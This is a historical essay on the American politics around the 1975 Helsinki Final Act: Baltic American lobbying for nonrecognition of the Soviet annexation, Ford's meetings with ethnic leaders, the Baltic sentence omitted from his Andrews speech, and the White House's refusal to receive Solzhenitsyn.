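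The Polish American Congress and the Ukrainian Congress Committee were umbrella bodies for much larger communities than the Baltic organisations represented, but only the Baltic organisations had an existing American policy that the summit might damage. Washington had never withheld recognition from Poland's communist government on the ground that Poland was occupied, and it treated Ukraine as part of the Soviet Union. Poland even stood to gain something from a promise to respect frontiers, since its western border ran through what had been Germany, and this may be one reason why some Polish American leaders were less hostile to the conference.

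Baltic Americans had defended nonrecognition since it began. Lithuanian Americans protested when Soviet troops took over in 1940, and that July the State Department condemned the occupation and Franklin Roosevelt froze Baltic assets in the United States. The money later supported the Lithuanian diplomats who stayed on. The policy needed continued advocacy because it was largely symbolic. Vitas (1989), in *U.S. Nonrecognition of the Soviet Occupation of Lithuania*, calls it mainly a moral sanction with relatively little concrete effect, though it did keep Baltic property out of Soviet hands in American courts.

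### Letters and sponsors

The 1975 campaign grew quickly after Bill Anderson, a Washington columnist for the Chicago Tribune, wrote on 15 March that Kissinger's State Department and the National Security Council staff were leaning towards "legalization" of the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states for the sake of détente. He expected a showdown at the summer conference.

Anderson's report was probably wrong about the law, since Kissinger told Ford in a memorandum that signing would not endorse Soviet control. But the visits of American diplomats to the Baltic capitals gave Baltic Americans some reason to believe it.

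Thousands of letters, telegrams and telephone calls followed. Bobelis estimated that the White House had received more than 6,000 letters and telegrams, but its staff acknowledged only about 1,000. Anderson was getting 20 to 30 messages a day. Representative Edward Derwinski of Illinois, the organisations' main ally in Congress, was getting hundreds. He told Anderson that few foreign policy questions in his time in the House had produced such a reaction.

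Derwinski used the mail as leverage. When the State Department sent its chief congressional liaison, Robert McCloskey, to see him, he told McCloskey to stop the "double talk" and produce a clear statement, or he would call for hearings after the recess. On 11 April, McCloskey signed the department's written assurance on nonrecognition, answering the House committee chairman's 26 February request for its views.

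The assurance did not end the alarm. On 28 April the president of the Lithuanian-American Community wrote to Congress about "persistent press reports" that Kissinger was inclined to recognise the annexation, and enclosed Anderson's columns. A Lithuanian group in Kenosha, Wisconsin, repeated the rumour on 31 May.

Many of the letters that the House Committee on International Relations printed with its May hearing came from small local groups, such as an Estonian society in Baltimore and a Lithuanian veterans' chapter in Los Angeles. On 18 May the New York Times reported that the United States was "diluting" its Baltic policy, and some letters repeated the claim in wording evidently copied from a common text. On 7 June Lithuanian clubs in Cicero, Illinois, and Beverly Shores, Indiana, each wrote of "strong indications" that the United States was diluting its policy, and a New Jersey group used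 almost the same words four days later. Organisations of other nationalities also helped, including the Czechoslovak National Council of America, which wrote in support of the Baltic resolution although Czechoslovakia's own frontiers were not in dispute.

The letter writers could ask Congress to pass specific resolutions. Derwinski and others had introduced a series of nearly identical ones in the House, and Senator Carl Curtis, a Nebraska Republican, had introduced one in the Senate. They urged the American delegation not to agree to any conference recognition of the annexation, and asked that nonrecognition remain American policy. These were concurrent resolutions, which express the opinion of Congress and do not bind the president.

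Anderson had counted nearly 50 sponsors in the spring. By May the Joint Baltic American Committee had sent Congress a list of 89 representatives, 52 Democrats and 37 Republicans. More than 40 percent of the names came from New York, New Jersey and Illinois, which all had large Eastern European communities. The list included liberals such as Edward Koch of New York and conservatives such as Philip Crane of Illinois. The senators included Barry Goldwater, Strom Thurmond and the Wisconsin liberal Gaylord Nelson.

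The list of sponsors was impressive, but signing it carried little political risk. The State Department had told Congress that it agreed with the resolutions' position on recognition, so a member could please Baltic voters without opposing the president or the summit. None of the seven members of Dante Fascell's subcommittee, which had to act on the House resolutions first, was a sponsor. On 16 June, six weeks before the signing of the Final Act, the Joint Baltic American Committee was still asking Fascell when it could expect action.

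On 20 November, more than three months after the signing, the full House Committee on International Relations sent a resolution to the House with its *Sense of House regarding status of Baltic States* (1975). According to a later U.S. Senate resolution, both chambers adopted such texts in December 1975. Senators and representatives declared that the Final Act had not changed the policy of nonrecognition. The spring resolutions had been meant to guide American negotiators, but by December the negotiations were over, and Congress was stating how it interpreted a document Ford had already signed. Still, the organisations now had another official statement that later administrations would find awkward to contradict.

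### The hearing of 6 May

Fascell's hearing lasted less than an hour and a half, and no one from the organisations testified. Assistant Secretary Arthur Hartman answered most of the questions, with help from his lawyer, Harold Russell. Fascell then kept the record open for 15 days for interested groups to file statements, and printed letters that arrived well after that. The organisations had to rely on those letters and on Derwinski, who belonged to the full committee but not to the subcommittee.

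Derwinski asked Hartman for more than letters to members of Congress. He wanted an American statement, attached to the conference document or made publicly at the conference, that "inviolability of frontiers" did not mean recognition of the Soviet seizure. Hartman replied that his testimony was itself the official position, but he was not sure whether the United States would say anything at the conference. When John Buchanan, an Alabama Republican, asked whether it would, Hartman answered, "No, I did not say what we would do at the Conference itself."

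Russell then gave Derwinski a better argument by explaining why the United States wanted the text to protect the rights of the four wartime allies in Berlin and Germany. He said the document would have no legal force, but some of its wording "could be considered a waiver of a legal position", so it was prudent to put a reservation on record. Derwinski replied that if Berlin needed such a statement, so did the Baltic states. Hartman promised to examine how the American position might be "stated more directly connected with the results", but he did not promise a disclaimer or make any firmer commitment that day.

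The Joint Baltic American Committee acknowledged in its letter that the Final Act would not be a treaty and would not change the legal status of the three Baltic states, but it feared that Ford's signature would accept their annexation by the Soviet Union "without officially stating so". In his letter, Bobelis compared the Act's frontier principle with the Kellogg-Briand Pact of the 1920s, in which governments had promised to settle disputes only by peaceful means. The Soviet Union and the Baltic states had all joined that pact, but the Soviet Union later invaded them. He argued that the frontier principle would protect the invader unless it made an exception for the Baltic states.

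Algimantas Gureckas of the Lithuanian-American Community warned against silence, writing that "rights, claims and positions vanish when they are no longer upheld and reaffirmed." He predicted that Soviet officials would later call continued nonrecognition a breach of the Final Act, and that the United States would then have to restate its position on the defensive.

The case against a disclaimer was reasonable. Hartman doubted that 35 governments would each interpret every decision, and he pointed out that Moscow could make its own unilateral statements. Fascell found it hard to support a disclaimer "where there is no legal need for it", though he could see a political reason for one. He told Derwinski that the American position on the Baltic states seemed to him "totally satisfactory".

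On this narrow point the organisations had the better argument. The United States was already seeking a reservation about Berlin, and no delegation objected when it later entered one about the section on military exercises. Moscow would have found a sentence about the Baltic states harder to ignore, but the procedure for adding one existed, and the administration preferred to give its assurances in Washington.

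### Emigration, and the protests in Helsinki

Snyder finds that American Jewish organisations worried mainly about how the agreement would affect emigration from the Soviet Union. In April, Hartman and Kissinger's adviser Sonnenfeldt had both heard the American Jewish Committee's complaint about human rights. Hartman told Fascell's subcommittee that a Jewish delegation, perhaps from the Committee, had a more technical concern. The conference text covered less than the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the delegation feared that governments might treat the shorter list as a replacement. Hartman said the final wording would rule that out.

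On 25 April Sonnenfeldt warned Kissinger, in a memorandum that the Office of the Historian has published, that the conference was becoming the next issue on which "an ethnic coalition plus others will belabor the Administration". Kissinger was more cynical, telling Ford the same day that Jewish critics were being tough on Moscow because polarisation helped them make the Arabs look like Soviet stooges. This may have been true of some critics, but it did not answer the complaint about human rights that Sonnenfeldt had just heard.

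Most Baltic organisations wanted a disclaimer or no signature at all, while campaigners for Soviet Jews wanted stronger promises and wanted Moscow to keep them.

On Wednesday 30 July, as leaders gathered in Helsinki for the summit, members of the International Women's Campaign for Soviet Jewry protested against Brezhnev on his way to the American embassy. They had learned what kind of limousine he would use, so they could pick it out from the 14 cars in his motorcade. On their banners, they told the Soviet Union to "Honor the Agreement" and give Soviet Jews human rights. Doreen Gainsford, a British campaigner, shouted at him that he was signing while persecuting Jews.

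Finnish police arrested nine women near the embassy, in front of the international press. The women came from eight countries, and one of them, Anne Robinson, was from the United States. Gainsford told the Jewish Telegraphic Agency that the police treated them well and released them without charge. Police also broke up a demonstration near the Mikhail Kalinin, the Soviet delegation's floating hotel. The women got a letter to the Finnish president, Urho Kekkonen, asking him to press Moscow to let Jews who wanted to emigrate leave promptly.

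These women were already citing the Final Act against the Soviet government two days before it was signed. Hartman had told the subcommittee in May that a public standard could work this way. Most American critics that summer gave the idea little weight.

Baltic exiles also planned to have a delegation in Helsinki. On 17 June, people inside the Soviet Union calling themselves representatives of the Estonian and Latvian democrats made many of the same points in a memorandum sent from Tallinn and Riga to every government at the conference. They reported that the secret police had been arresting and questioning people in Tallinn for months, and that five men faced a show trial for having appealed to the United Nations.

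The *Estonian and Latvian Memorandum to the Conference on Security and Cooperation* (1975) praised Western negotiators for linking détente to the free movement of people and ideas. It asked governments to make human rights the main condition of security and to restore Baltic independence, but it did not ask Western leaders to stay at home. The appeal probably came too late to help the American campaign, since the émigré journal *Lituanus*, which printed it that autumn, described it as recently received.

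They also supplied figures that the American organisations had lacked. Between 1970 and 1973, migration from other Soviet republics added 60,000 people to Latvia's population, twice the natural increase. Latvians fell from 62 per cent of their republic's population in 1959 to under 57 per cent in 1970, and Estonians from almost 75 to 68 per cent of theirs. These figures support the fear that the two nations could become minorities in their own republics. The Lithuanian-American Community claimed that nonrecognition discouraged Soviet settlers, but any such effect was too small to stop the trend in Latvia and Estonia.

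### The meeting of 27 February

Ford first tried to reassure Baltic Americans before most newspapers had noticed the conference. Derwinski gave the White House a list of nine supporters of Baltic independence he wanted the president to see during the regular time set aside for members of Congress. Anderson used sources in three cities to reconstruct what followed.

The National Security Council staff objected that the visitors would seek publicity and damage delicate dealings with Moscow. Ford's staff insisted on the meeting, and the two sides compromised by letting the visitors come if they talked about domestic matters and did not publicise the meeting. The arrangement failed when a Tribune reporter noticed Derwinski's car parked beside the council's office.

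No president had received Baltic activists since John F. Kennedy in 1962. Ford told his visitors that he sympathised with the Baltic people and knew about their situation from Julius Riekstins, an old friend from his home city of Grand Rapids who was present. He reaffirmed the US policy of not recognising the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states. Bobelis recalled that Ford also asked for their help in getting his defence budget through Congress.

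Bobelis then told a correspondent for the Voice of America, the government's foreign broadcasting service, that he was pleased with Ford's concern. The administration should have wanted Baltic listeners to hear this, but according to Anderson, a call from the National Security Council stopped the programme before it aired. The staff also marked photographs of a smiling Ford with his guests as not for publication, and tried to have the White House reprimand Derwinski for meddling in foreign affairs.

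The suppression failed. Radio Liberty, another station that received American public money, sent the interview to its European transmitters for a Lithuanian broadcast, and Anderson obtained the story. In May the Joint Baltic American Committee cited the cancelled programme to Fascell as a sign of "unofficial" recognition. A Baltic committee in Detroit, which had written to thank Ford in April, asked Fascell to investigate what it called a violation of free speech. The Detroit committee blamed the State Department and the others blamed the National Security Council, both of which Kissinger ran.

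Baltic Americans mostly continued to trust Ford himself. He had recently helped free Simas Kudirka, a Lithuanian sailor who had leapt onto a US Coast Guard ship in 1970, only for the Americans to hand him back to the Soviets. According to Anderson, Ford asked Brezhnev to release Kudirka as a sign of good faith, and Brezhnev agreed on condition that nobody boasted about it. Many of the letters to Congress treated Kissinger as the problem, which suited Ford as long as he could distance himself from Kissinger's decisions.

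### Sixteen leaders in the Cabinet Room

By late July the protests had broadened and Ford was about to leave. Kissinger advised him to use a meeting with ethnic leaders to explain that the Final Act was not a treaty, would not harm Baltic Americans and might help peace in Europe. Derwinski organised the meeting. Sixteen leaders and seven members of Congress came to the Cabinet Room at 11.10 a.m. on 25 July and stayed for 45 minutes. Kissinger was due to leave after about ten minutes for a press conference.

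Ford read out the statement that became his standard defence, including the sentences on the Baltic states, and his visitors applauded. Then he took questions. Nine of the sixteen leaders spoke, according to the White House record, now at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library.

| Speaker | Organisation | What he asked for or said | Ford's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mikulas Ferjencik | Czechoslovak National Council of America | A short message telling people behind the Iron Curtain that America was not abandoning them | The statement already did this |
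| Paul Dargis | Lithuanian American Alliance | Repeat the Baltic passage in Helsinki, in the hall, to the press or to a Baltic delegation | He would consider it |
| Frank Vodrazka | Czechoslovak Society of America | Address Eastern Europeans directly, and ask Moscow to withdraw its army from Czechoslovakia | The visitors could interpret the statement for them; he would consider the appeal |
| Joseph Lesawyer | Ukrainian National Association | Raise the case of Valentyn Moroz, a Ukrainian prisoner | He had already done so and would follow up |
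| Andras Pogany | Hungarian Freedom Fighters Association | Called the trip a disappointment and a gift to Soviet propaganda | None recorded |
| Aloysius Mazewski | Polish National Alliance | Issue a statement at the signing on free movement and self-determination | He would see whether it fitted his speech |
| Mike Bachar | Byelorussian Congress Committee | An hour of Voice of America broadcasts in Belarusian | None recorded |
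| Kazys Bobelis | Lithuanian American Council | Thanked Ford, and warned about Soviet money in Portugal | None recorded |
| Lev Dobriansky | Ukrainian Congress Committee | Repeat the assurances at Andrews Air Force Base and in Bonn | "Yes" to a remark on troop talks, then thanks |

Most of these men wanted Ford to repeat in public, preferably in Europe, what he had just said in Washington. The statement itself satisfied them, but they doubted that anyone in Eastern Europe would hear it.

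Mazewski asked whether the Voice of America would definitely carry Ford's statement. Five months earlier, the administration had stopped the station from broadcasting a friendly report. Ford answered less firmly than he could have, saying that it was an official presidential statement and that he "would think they could carry it." Derwinski said he was sure they would. Clement Zablocki, a Wisconsin Democrat, warned that they were "assuming a great deal" and would have to follow through.

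Dobriansky was the most enthusiastic, declaring himself "overwhelmed" by the statement, though he expected Moscow to make Helsinki a major propaganda tool. Bobelis told Ford, "we believe in you". Pogany was not persuaded and reminded the president that Republicans were among the disappointed. The record contains no comments from the Latvian or Estonian representative, so their views are unclear.

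Mazewski took a position between theirs. His Polish National Alliance had prepared a memorandum that supported Ford's attendance, with reservations. He agreed with Pogany that people were upset, and he thought the State Department was trying too hard to please the Russians. But he told Ford that staying away would be "a greater catastrophe". The organisations did not all oppose the trip, though newspaper readers might have thought they did.

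The Polish groups were also hard to classify as supporters or opponents. Snyder counts the president of the Polish American Congress among those who wrote to Ford in strong opposition. Mazewski held that office too, so his support in the Cabinet Room may have been more reluctant than it appears in the record. The president of the Baltic World Conference also wrote against the agreement.

The members of Congress were warmer than the leaders they had come with. Daniel Flood, a Pennsylvania Democrat, said he had not seen such a meeting in 30 years. Dan Rostenkowski, a Chicago Democrat just back from Poland, reported that officials and ordinary people there were excited about Ford's visit. Ford also promised to include representatives of ethnic groups in the White House's regional meetings on subjects such as energy, which were usually for 600 to 800 people, and to put someone on his staff in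 charge of this.

The meeting worked for a few hours. A news release that day stressed that no president had ever met such a cross-section of ethnic leaders before an international conference. Derwinski called Ford's decision to attend "proper". Snyder quotes a historian of Polish American politics who judges that the meeting "temporarily defused" the criticism.

### The sentence Ford left out

Dobriansky had asked for a similar statement at Andrews Air Force Base, where Ford would board his plane the next morning. Ford's speechwriters had prepared one. Their draft said that the United States had never recognised the Soviet incorporation of the Baltic states "and is not going to do so at Helsinki". Reporters received the text on Friday night, on condition that they hold it until Ford spoke.

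Kissinger was furious when he saw the sentence, because he thought it would insult the Soviet leaders. His biographer Walter Isaacson, whom Snyder follows here, reports that Kissinger told two of Ford's aides, "You will pay for this! I tell you, heads will roll." Kissinger insisted that Ford not say the sentence, and Ford left it out when he spoke at Andrews on 26 July about the long negotiations and the good the agreement might do.

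The reporters compared Ford's spoken remarks with the written text they had. When Ford's press secretary, Ron Nessen, suggested in Bonn later that day that the differences were minor, one reporter pointed out that Ford had dropped the Baltic sentence and a passage on the peaceful adjustment of frontiers. Americans worried about the Final Act wanted these two assurances most. European newspapers carried the story the next day.

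The omission did not change American policy. Ford had made the same commitment in the Cabinet Room the day before, and the White House had published it. Probably few people would have missed the sentence if it had never been in the draft, but the obvious explanation for its removal was that someone had not wanted to offend Moscow. Kissinger's reaction suggests that this explanation was correct. The explanation also fitted what Baltic Americans already knew about the cancelled broadcast in February.

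On 28 July, Jackson wrote that Ford had been "either intimidated by Brezhnev or cajoled by Kissinger" into backing away from the principled American position on the Baltic and Eastern European peoples. Ford had spent the previous Friday trying to show that the policy was his own, and either explanation implied that it was not.

Derwinski had more to lose than Jackson, since he had brought the leaders to the White House and publicly endorsed the trip. He asked Jack Marsh, one of Ford's senior aides, to warn the travelling party. In *Helsinki Trip*, Marsh (1975) passed the message to Dick Cheney on 29 July, three days before the signing. He reported that the missing reference had caused "repercussions" among the ethnic groups and that Derwinski wanted a public statement on the Baltic states while Ford was still in Europe. Alphonzo Bell, a California Republican, had written asking for the same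 thing at the close of the conference.

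## Solzhenitsyn's warnings and the refused White House meeting

A month before Ford dropped the Baltic sentence from his speech, his staff turned away Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, the best-known critic of the Soviet government then living in the West, for much the same reason. Solzhenitsyn had served as an artillery officer until 1945, when the secret police arrested him for insulting Stalin in a letter, and he spent the next eight years in labour camps. He won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1970 and later published a long history of the camps, *The Gulag Archipelago*. The Soviet government expelled him in February 1974.

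Solzhenitsyn gave three speeches in the United States that summer, to AFL-CIO audiences in Washington on 30 June and New York on 9 July, and to members of Congress on 15 July. *Warning to the West* collects all three, which contain little about the European conference and hardly mention frontiers. Unlike the Baltic organisations, which wanted one more sentence on the record, Solzhenitsyn thought no wording could make a Soviet promise reliable.

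### What he told the unions

Solzhenitsyn began by telling the Washington dinner that for at least forty years the West had been making concessions to Moscow under names such as "trade", "recognition of realities" and now "détente", and had got nothing back. Americans fed millions of Russians during the famine of 1921, and the Soviet press later called the relief effort a spy ring. During the Second World War, American volunteers collected warm clothes and canned food for Soviet citizens. Solzhenitsyn first heard of these gifts when he toured the United States in 1975. Soviet soldiers whom the Americans freed from German camps received ten-year sentences when they went home, because they had seen how people lived in the West.

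The White House prepared an answer for reporters the next day, saying that Ford wanted better relations "based on strict reciprocity". Solzhenitsyn said such reciprocity had never existed. His history was not always reliable: he claimed that the West had "silently recognized" the occupation of the Baltic states at Yalta, ignoring the American nonrecognition policy.

His second argument was that the Soviet government could not be trusted to keep its agreements. "And what are the signatures of these people worth?" he asked. He said a government that answers to no parliament, free press or public opinion can break its word overnight, and that until such controls existed the West had "absolutely no guarantee". In New York he added that Poland had signed a treaty with the communists in 1921 and the Baltic states had signed treaties of friendship, and Moscow had attacked or annexed them all. He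 also said that the men who signed agreements with Americans were sending healthy people to psychiatric hospitals, and asked why they should treat foreigners any better.

The argument is serious, but it would rule out almost any agreement with a dictatorship, including agreements that the other side can check. Solzhenitsyn accused Moscow of breaking the limits on missiles and radar in the first strategic arms agreements, and Americans could make that accusation only because they could observe Soviet weapons without the help of a free Soviet press. The argument is much stronger against basket three, because satellites could not show whether Soviet officials had "favourably considered" an application to visit family abroad.

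Solzhenitsyn called détente "as necessary as air" but set three conditions for it: disarmament that included the weapons governments use against their own people, a Soviet leadership answerable to its public, and an end to hostile propaganda.

The Helsinki agreement met none of Solzhenitsyn's conditions. He said Soviet negotiators concede nothing for a long time, then give in a little, and the West rejoices and hurries to sign. After two years of talks, he said, a few women would be able to marry foreigners and a few journalists would be able to travel more. He called the result "the funeral of Eastern Europe". In New York he compared it to a mass grave and asked Americans not to send shovels to the gravediggers.

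### "Interfere more and more"

Solzhenitsyn said Communist leaders wanted to strangle their citizens in peace and quiet, and he told Americans, "Interfere more and more. Interfere as much as you can." This demand, his most quoted, directly contradicted the Final Act's sixth principle, on non-intervention.

Solzhenitsyn had mostly economic measures in mind. Western firms had recently taken the latest police surveillance equipment to an exhibition in Moscow and were ready to sell it there, until protests in the United States stopped the deal. He wanted an end to sales and loans of this kind. He predicted that if the Soviet economy had to manage alone for ten or fifteen years, the government would have to cut its military spending to feed and clothe people, and "the system will be forced to relax". He admitted that Western companies might be too competitive to keep to such a policy.

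Some newspapers reported after the first speech that Solzhenitsyn wanted the United States to liberate Russia. He denied this on 9 July, saying he had always told his countrymen to rely on themselves and never to plead for rescue. He also denied wanting a return to the Cold War, which he believed the Soviet side had never stopped. When he addressed Congress on 15 July, he talked less about policy and more about Soviet prisons, which had just introduced forced labour in solitary cells.

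### "A burr under the Soviet saddle"

The White House decided against a meeting before Solzhenitsyn said any of this. Conservative Republican senators Jesse Helms of North Carolina and Strom Thurmond of South Carolina wanted Ford to see him on Monday 30 June, the day of the dinner. According to the notes and memoranda in *Solzhenitsyn, Alexander* (Rourke, 1975), Russ Rourke, who worked for Ford's aide Jack Marsh, discussed the request with Helms's office on 20 June. He had already raised it with Brent Scowcroft, Kissinger's deputy at the National Security Council, whose staff promised a quick answer.

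On 26 June the Council's staff replied that they "would not recommend" a meeting, because Solzhenitsyn was "a burr under the Soviet saddle" and receiving him would be something of an insult to Moscow. Rourke warned Marsh to consider how the senators would react. But after going through what he called a "diplomatic turn-down routine" with their aides, he was confident that the refusal would have no political consequences.

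Helms telephoned Rourke on 30 June and told him that Solzhenitsyn was a Christian and a friend of America who deserved the courtesy of three minutes. "We have Communists running in-and-out of the White House every day," he complained. He asked that Ford call or write to him to explain the refusal.

Marsh's office later revised its own record. On 14 July, with the affair still in the newspapers, Marsh asked for a note on the June memorandum saying that Helms's aide had told the White House to stop pursuing the meeting. The version in the file is dated 27 June, but it describes a telephone conversation the following Monday in which Helms disowned what his aide had said.

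Kissinger's part is harder to establish. *Helsinki Summit, July 20–August 8, 1975*, a chapter of the State Department's documentary record, quotes at length from his memoirs, in which he dates the senators' request to 2 July and says that he was on holiday in the Virgin Islands and heard about the decision afterwards from Scowcroft. According to the White House notes, the first contact came twelve days earlier. Kissinger also gave a different account at a news conference on 16 July 1975. The transcript at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library records him saying that he was out of town but that "my office was asked, and I gave my opinion". Either way, Scowcroft knew what Kissinger thought, so Ford was unlikely to get independent advice from the Council's staff.

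### The crowded schedule

Press secretary Ron Nessen told reporters on 2 July that there had been no room on the president's schedule that Monday. The transcript, in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Solzhenitsyn on Detente* (1975), shows that reporters quickly undermined this excuse. One had learned from the AFL-CIO that Solzhenitsyn would be in Washington all week. Another asked why Ford had found time for two Soviet generals marking the 38th anniversary of a flight over the North Pole. Solzhenitsyn had ridiculed that visit at the dinner, asking whether thirty-eight years was any kind of anniversary.

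Nessen then offered another explanation, saying that the president liked some substance in his meetings for "image reasons" and that it was not clear what Ford would gain from meeting Solzhenitsyn that he had not gained from reading the speech. By 7 July, after Helms had attacked the decision not to meet him in the Senate, Nessen had conceded that a meeting would have foreign policy implications.

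The columnist George Will criticized the White House's explanations for refusing the meeting in the Washington Post on 11 July. Aides had reportedly said that Ford should not help Solzhenitsyn sell his books. Ford had just posed on the White House lawn kicking a ball with the Brazilian footballer Pelé, whose American employers were paying him $4.5 million to promote their sport. Will noted that Brezhnev disapproved of Solzhenitsyn but not of Pelé. He also reported that some aides had questioned the novelist's sanity. Ford privately called Solzhenitsyn "a goddamn horse's ass" who wanted publicity for his books and lectures, according to The American Spectator (2010), which cites a historian's account based on Nessen.

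### Cheney and Friedersdorf ask Ford to reconsider

Dick Cheney, then deputy to the White House chief of staff, Donald Rumsfeld, wanted to reverse the decision. On 8 July he gave Rumsfeld four reasons, which Cheney (1975), in *Solzhenitsyn*, a file of his papers, preserves:

- Refusing to see Solzhenitsyn misread détente, which meant a reduction in tension and not that relations were "all sweetness and light".
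- A meeting would show that signing agreements with Moscow did not mean approving of its government.
- The Senate would have to ratify a second strategic arms treaty, and Ford would need conservatives to trust him.
- Ford was known for listening to anyone, so the refusal was out of character.

Cheney proposed telling Brezhnev in advance that the meeting was for domestic purposes, which Kissinger could explain to Gromyko when he saw him soon in Geneva. The third reason for the meeting was the shrewdest, since it treated the goodwill of the Republican right as something détente needed. Kissinger was protecting Ford's relations with Brezhnev, but détente also needed support in the Senate.

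By 11 July the staff had drafted a new public line, that Ford would be happy to see Solzhenitsyn if Solzhenitsyn wished it. Scowcroft's own staff had advised against a meeting for fear of insulting Moscow, but he did not object to the new line and even suggested that Ford say a meeting would not harm relations with Moscow. That weekend Nessen read Cheney and Marsh a proposed statement that also discussed Soviet relations. They cabled back that it would be better to say nothing than to link the two subjects.

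On 12 July, Max Friedersdorf, who handled Ford's dealings with Congress, suggested a lunch for Solzhenitsyn with the dancer Rudolf Nureyev and the cellist Mstislav Rostropovich, two other Russian exiles, so that the White House could present it as an artistic occasion. In *Memorandum From the President's Deputy Assistant (Friedersdorf) to President Ford*, which Ford initialled, he warned that the issue was hurting Ford with both conservatives and liberals. If détente could not survive a meeting with Solzhenitsyn, he wrote, "it will fall on some other account".

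Kissinger was back from Europe the next day and told Ford, "I hope you won't see Solzhenitsyn before you see Brezhnev," according to *Helsinki Summit, July 20–August 8, 1975*. Ford said Solzhenitsyn had been pretty good on television. Kissinger replied, "What would our guys say if he entertained someone trying to overthrow you?" Ford said, "We took a lot of flak," but thought the worst was over.

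### The statement of 21 July

Solzhenitsyn answered the open invitation on 21 July with a statement. The copy in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Presidential Handwriting, 7/21/1975* (1975) bears a stamp showing that Ford had seen it. Solzhenitsyn had read that the president preferred "substantive" meetings to "symbolic" ones, and he entirely agreed. But he said Ford was about to sign "the betrayal of Eastern Europe" and "to acknowledge officially its slavery forever". He had no hope of dissuading Ford, he said, or he would have asked for a meeting himself.

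He incorrectly called the document a treaty and noted in passing that Western European leaders would also sign it. The New York Times put the story on its front page the next day, four days before Ford's departure.

The refusal damaged Ford more than the speeches had. The speeches divided people, but someone who thought Solzhenitsyn wrong about Roosevelt, Vietnam and trade could still think that an American president should be free to meet him. On 4 July a Washington Post editorial praised Solzhenitsyn's courage but advised readers to treat his views on foreign policy with care, since Americans had spent years learning not to make foreign policy a moral crusade. Four days later the paper's cartoonist, Herblock, mocked Ford for hiding until Solzhenitsyn had gone. The New York Times, which opposed Solzhenitsyn's programme of isolating the Soviet economy, asked, "Does President Ford know the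 difference between détente and appeasement?"

The refusal also gave critics evidence for their charge that détente made Washington timid. The charge had been hard to prove, and the administration could answer that policy had not changed. Now critics had an example that anyone could understand, in which fear of Soviet displeasure had decided whom the president could see at home. Will wrote that Brezhnev had acquired "veto power over the appointments calendar". Time reported that Jackson had said Ford and Kissinger were "cowering in fear", and judged that Kissinger had misread the public. Each new excuse then suggested that the administration knew its real reason would be unpopular.

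Twenty-five senators had signed an invitation to a reception in Solzhenitsyn's honour, though few of them could have shared all his opinions. They included Helms and Jackson, but also liberals such as Hubert Humphrey, Frank Church and Jacob Javits.

The effect of the snub lasted, though we cannot separate it from the effects of that summer's other troubles. In August the White House searched its records to deny a rumour that Ford had refused the meeting under a secret agreement with Moscow. Reagan used the affair against Ford in the 1976 primaries. In September 1976 the press office was still drafting answers about Solzhenitsyn, including one for a column alleging that a Kissinger aide had called him a fascist, which the aide denied. The Office of the Historian chose the refusal to illustrate how the struggle over détente continued throughout Ford's presidency, and the historian David Tal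 calls Kissinger's reaction a "blatant example" of his "frantic commitment" to détente and the arms talks.

A meeting between Ford and Solzhenitsyn might have irritated Brezhnev, but it is hard to believe he would have given up the summit he had wanted for years over it.

### Kissinger's answer, and Sakharov's

Kissinger defended himself calmly at the 16 July news conference. He called Solzhenitsyn one of the greatest writers of the period and said the country could safely listen to him, but that the "symbolic effect" of a meeting with senior officials could be a disadvantage. He said Solzhenitsyn's views amounted to a demand to overthrow the Soviet system, so the United States would face "a considerable threat of military conflict" if they became national policy.

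Kissinger overstated what Solzhenitsyn had asked for. A week earlier Solzhenitsyn had rejected the idea of an American rescue, and he wanted a trade boycott, not a war. Still, Kissinger was right that Solzhenitsyn gave too little thought to risk. Solzhenitsyn cited Finland in 1939, Berlin in 1948, Korea in 1950 and Cuba in 1962 as proof that firmness works without causing a world conflict. But Finland lost a tenth of its territory, and the Korean War killed more than 30,000 Americans. Over Cuba, Kennedy had privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, though few people knew that in 1975.

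The columnist Joseph Kraft made a more practical objection in the Washington Post on 3 July. If Washington treated communism as a single evil, he argued, it could no longer play China off against the Soviet Union, which he considered its best weapon. Jorge Domínguez, a Harvard political scientist who disliked the Helsinki agreement, wrote in a letter printed in *Of Solzhenitsyn and Shopping Lists* that détente was principally about making the world safer for children. He thought the world was already safer for his daughters than it had been for him at their age, in 1948 and 1951.

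Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and the leading dissident still in Moscow, disagreed in part with Solzhenitsyn. He shared Solzhenitsyn's fear of a détente that left the Soviet Union closed, and in 1973 he had publicly urged Congress to adopt Jackson's conditions on trade. But he also wanted arms control, and he thought agreements could help open the country. When he won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975, the authorities would not let him travel, so his wife, Elena Bonner, read his lecture in Oslo that December. In it he welcomed the Final Act for linking international security with human rights.

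In a BBC interview in March 1976, Solzhenitsyn gave a fair account of his disagreement with Sakharov. He said Sakharov considered Western help decisive for Russians' liberation, while he himself believed they could rely only on themselves. Both hoped for gradual change and not another revolution. Yet Solzhenitsyn's own experience supported Sakharov's view. He told the interviewer that Western anger in the autumn of 1973 had frightened the Soviet leaders into exiling him, though they would have preferred to imprison him. He argued that the West had since grown too weak for such a campaign to succeed again.

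He also complained that Western journalists in Moscow, grateful for their new freedom to travel, had stopped accepting news of persecution. To show what the "spirit of Helsinki" meant for Russians, he described how men had dragged the dissident Malva Landa into a car on a busy street while hundreds of people walked past. Ten weeks later Landa and Bonner helped found a Moscow group that used the Final Act to publicise Soviet abuses, so Sakharov was the better judge of the agreement's value to dissidents.

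### How his predictions turned out

Solzhenitsyn made many forecasts in these speeches and in the BBC interview, and most of those about the balance of power were wrong.

| What he said | What happened |
|---|---|
| Portugal would very shortly count as a member of the Warsaw Pact | Portugal held free parliamentary elections in April 1976 and stayed in NATO |
| The West had lost India in 1975 | Indira Gandhi called an election in 1977, lost it and left office |
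| The Soviet lead in arms would grow to 2 to 1, then 3 to 1 and finally 5 to 1 | The Soviet nuclear stockpile overtook the American one in the late 1970s, but was less than twice as large at its peak |
| The victors in Vietnam would kill a million people and imprison four or five million | Most estimates are far lower, though Hanoi sent hundreds of thousands to camps |
| The Khmer Rouge were committing genocide in Cambodia | They caused well over a million deaths by 1979 |
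| The West was close to collapse, and nothing unexpected would happen in the Soviet Union | The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 |

Solzhenitsyn understood what communist governments did to the people under their control, and he was right about Cambodia within three months of the Khmer Rouge victory, when many people in the West still doubted the reports. He was much less reliable on how far these governments could expand, because he treated every communist gain as permanent and every Western retreat as part of one long surrender.

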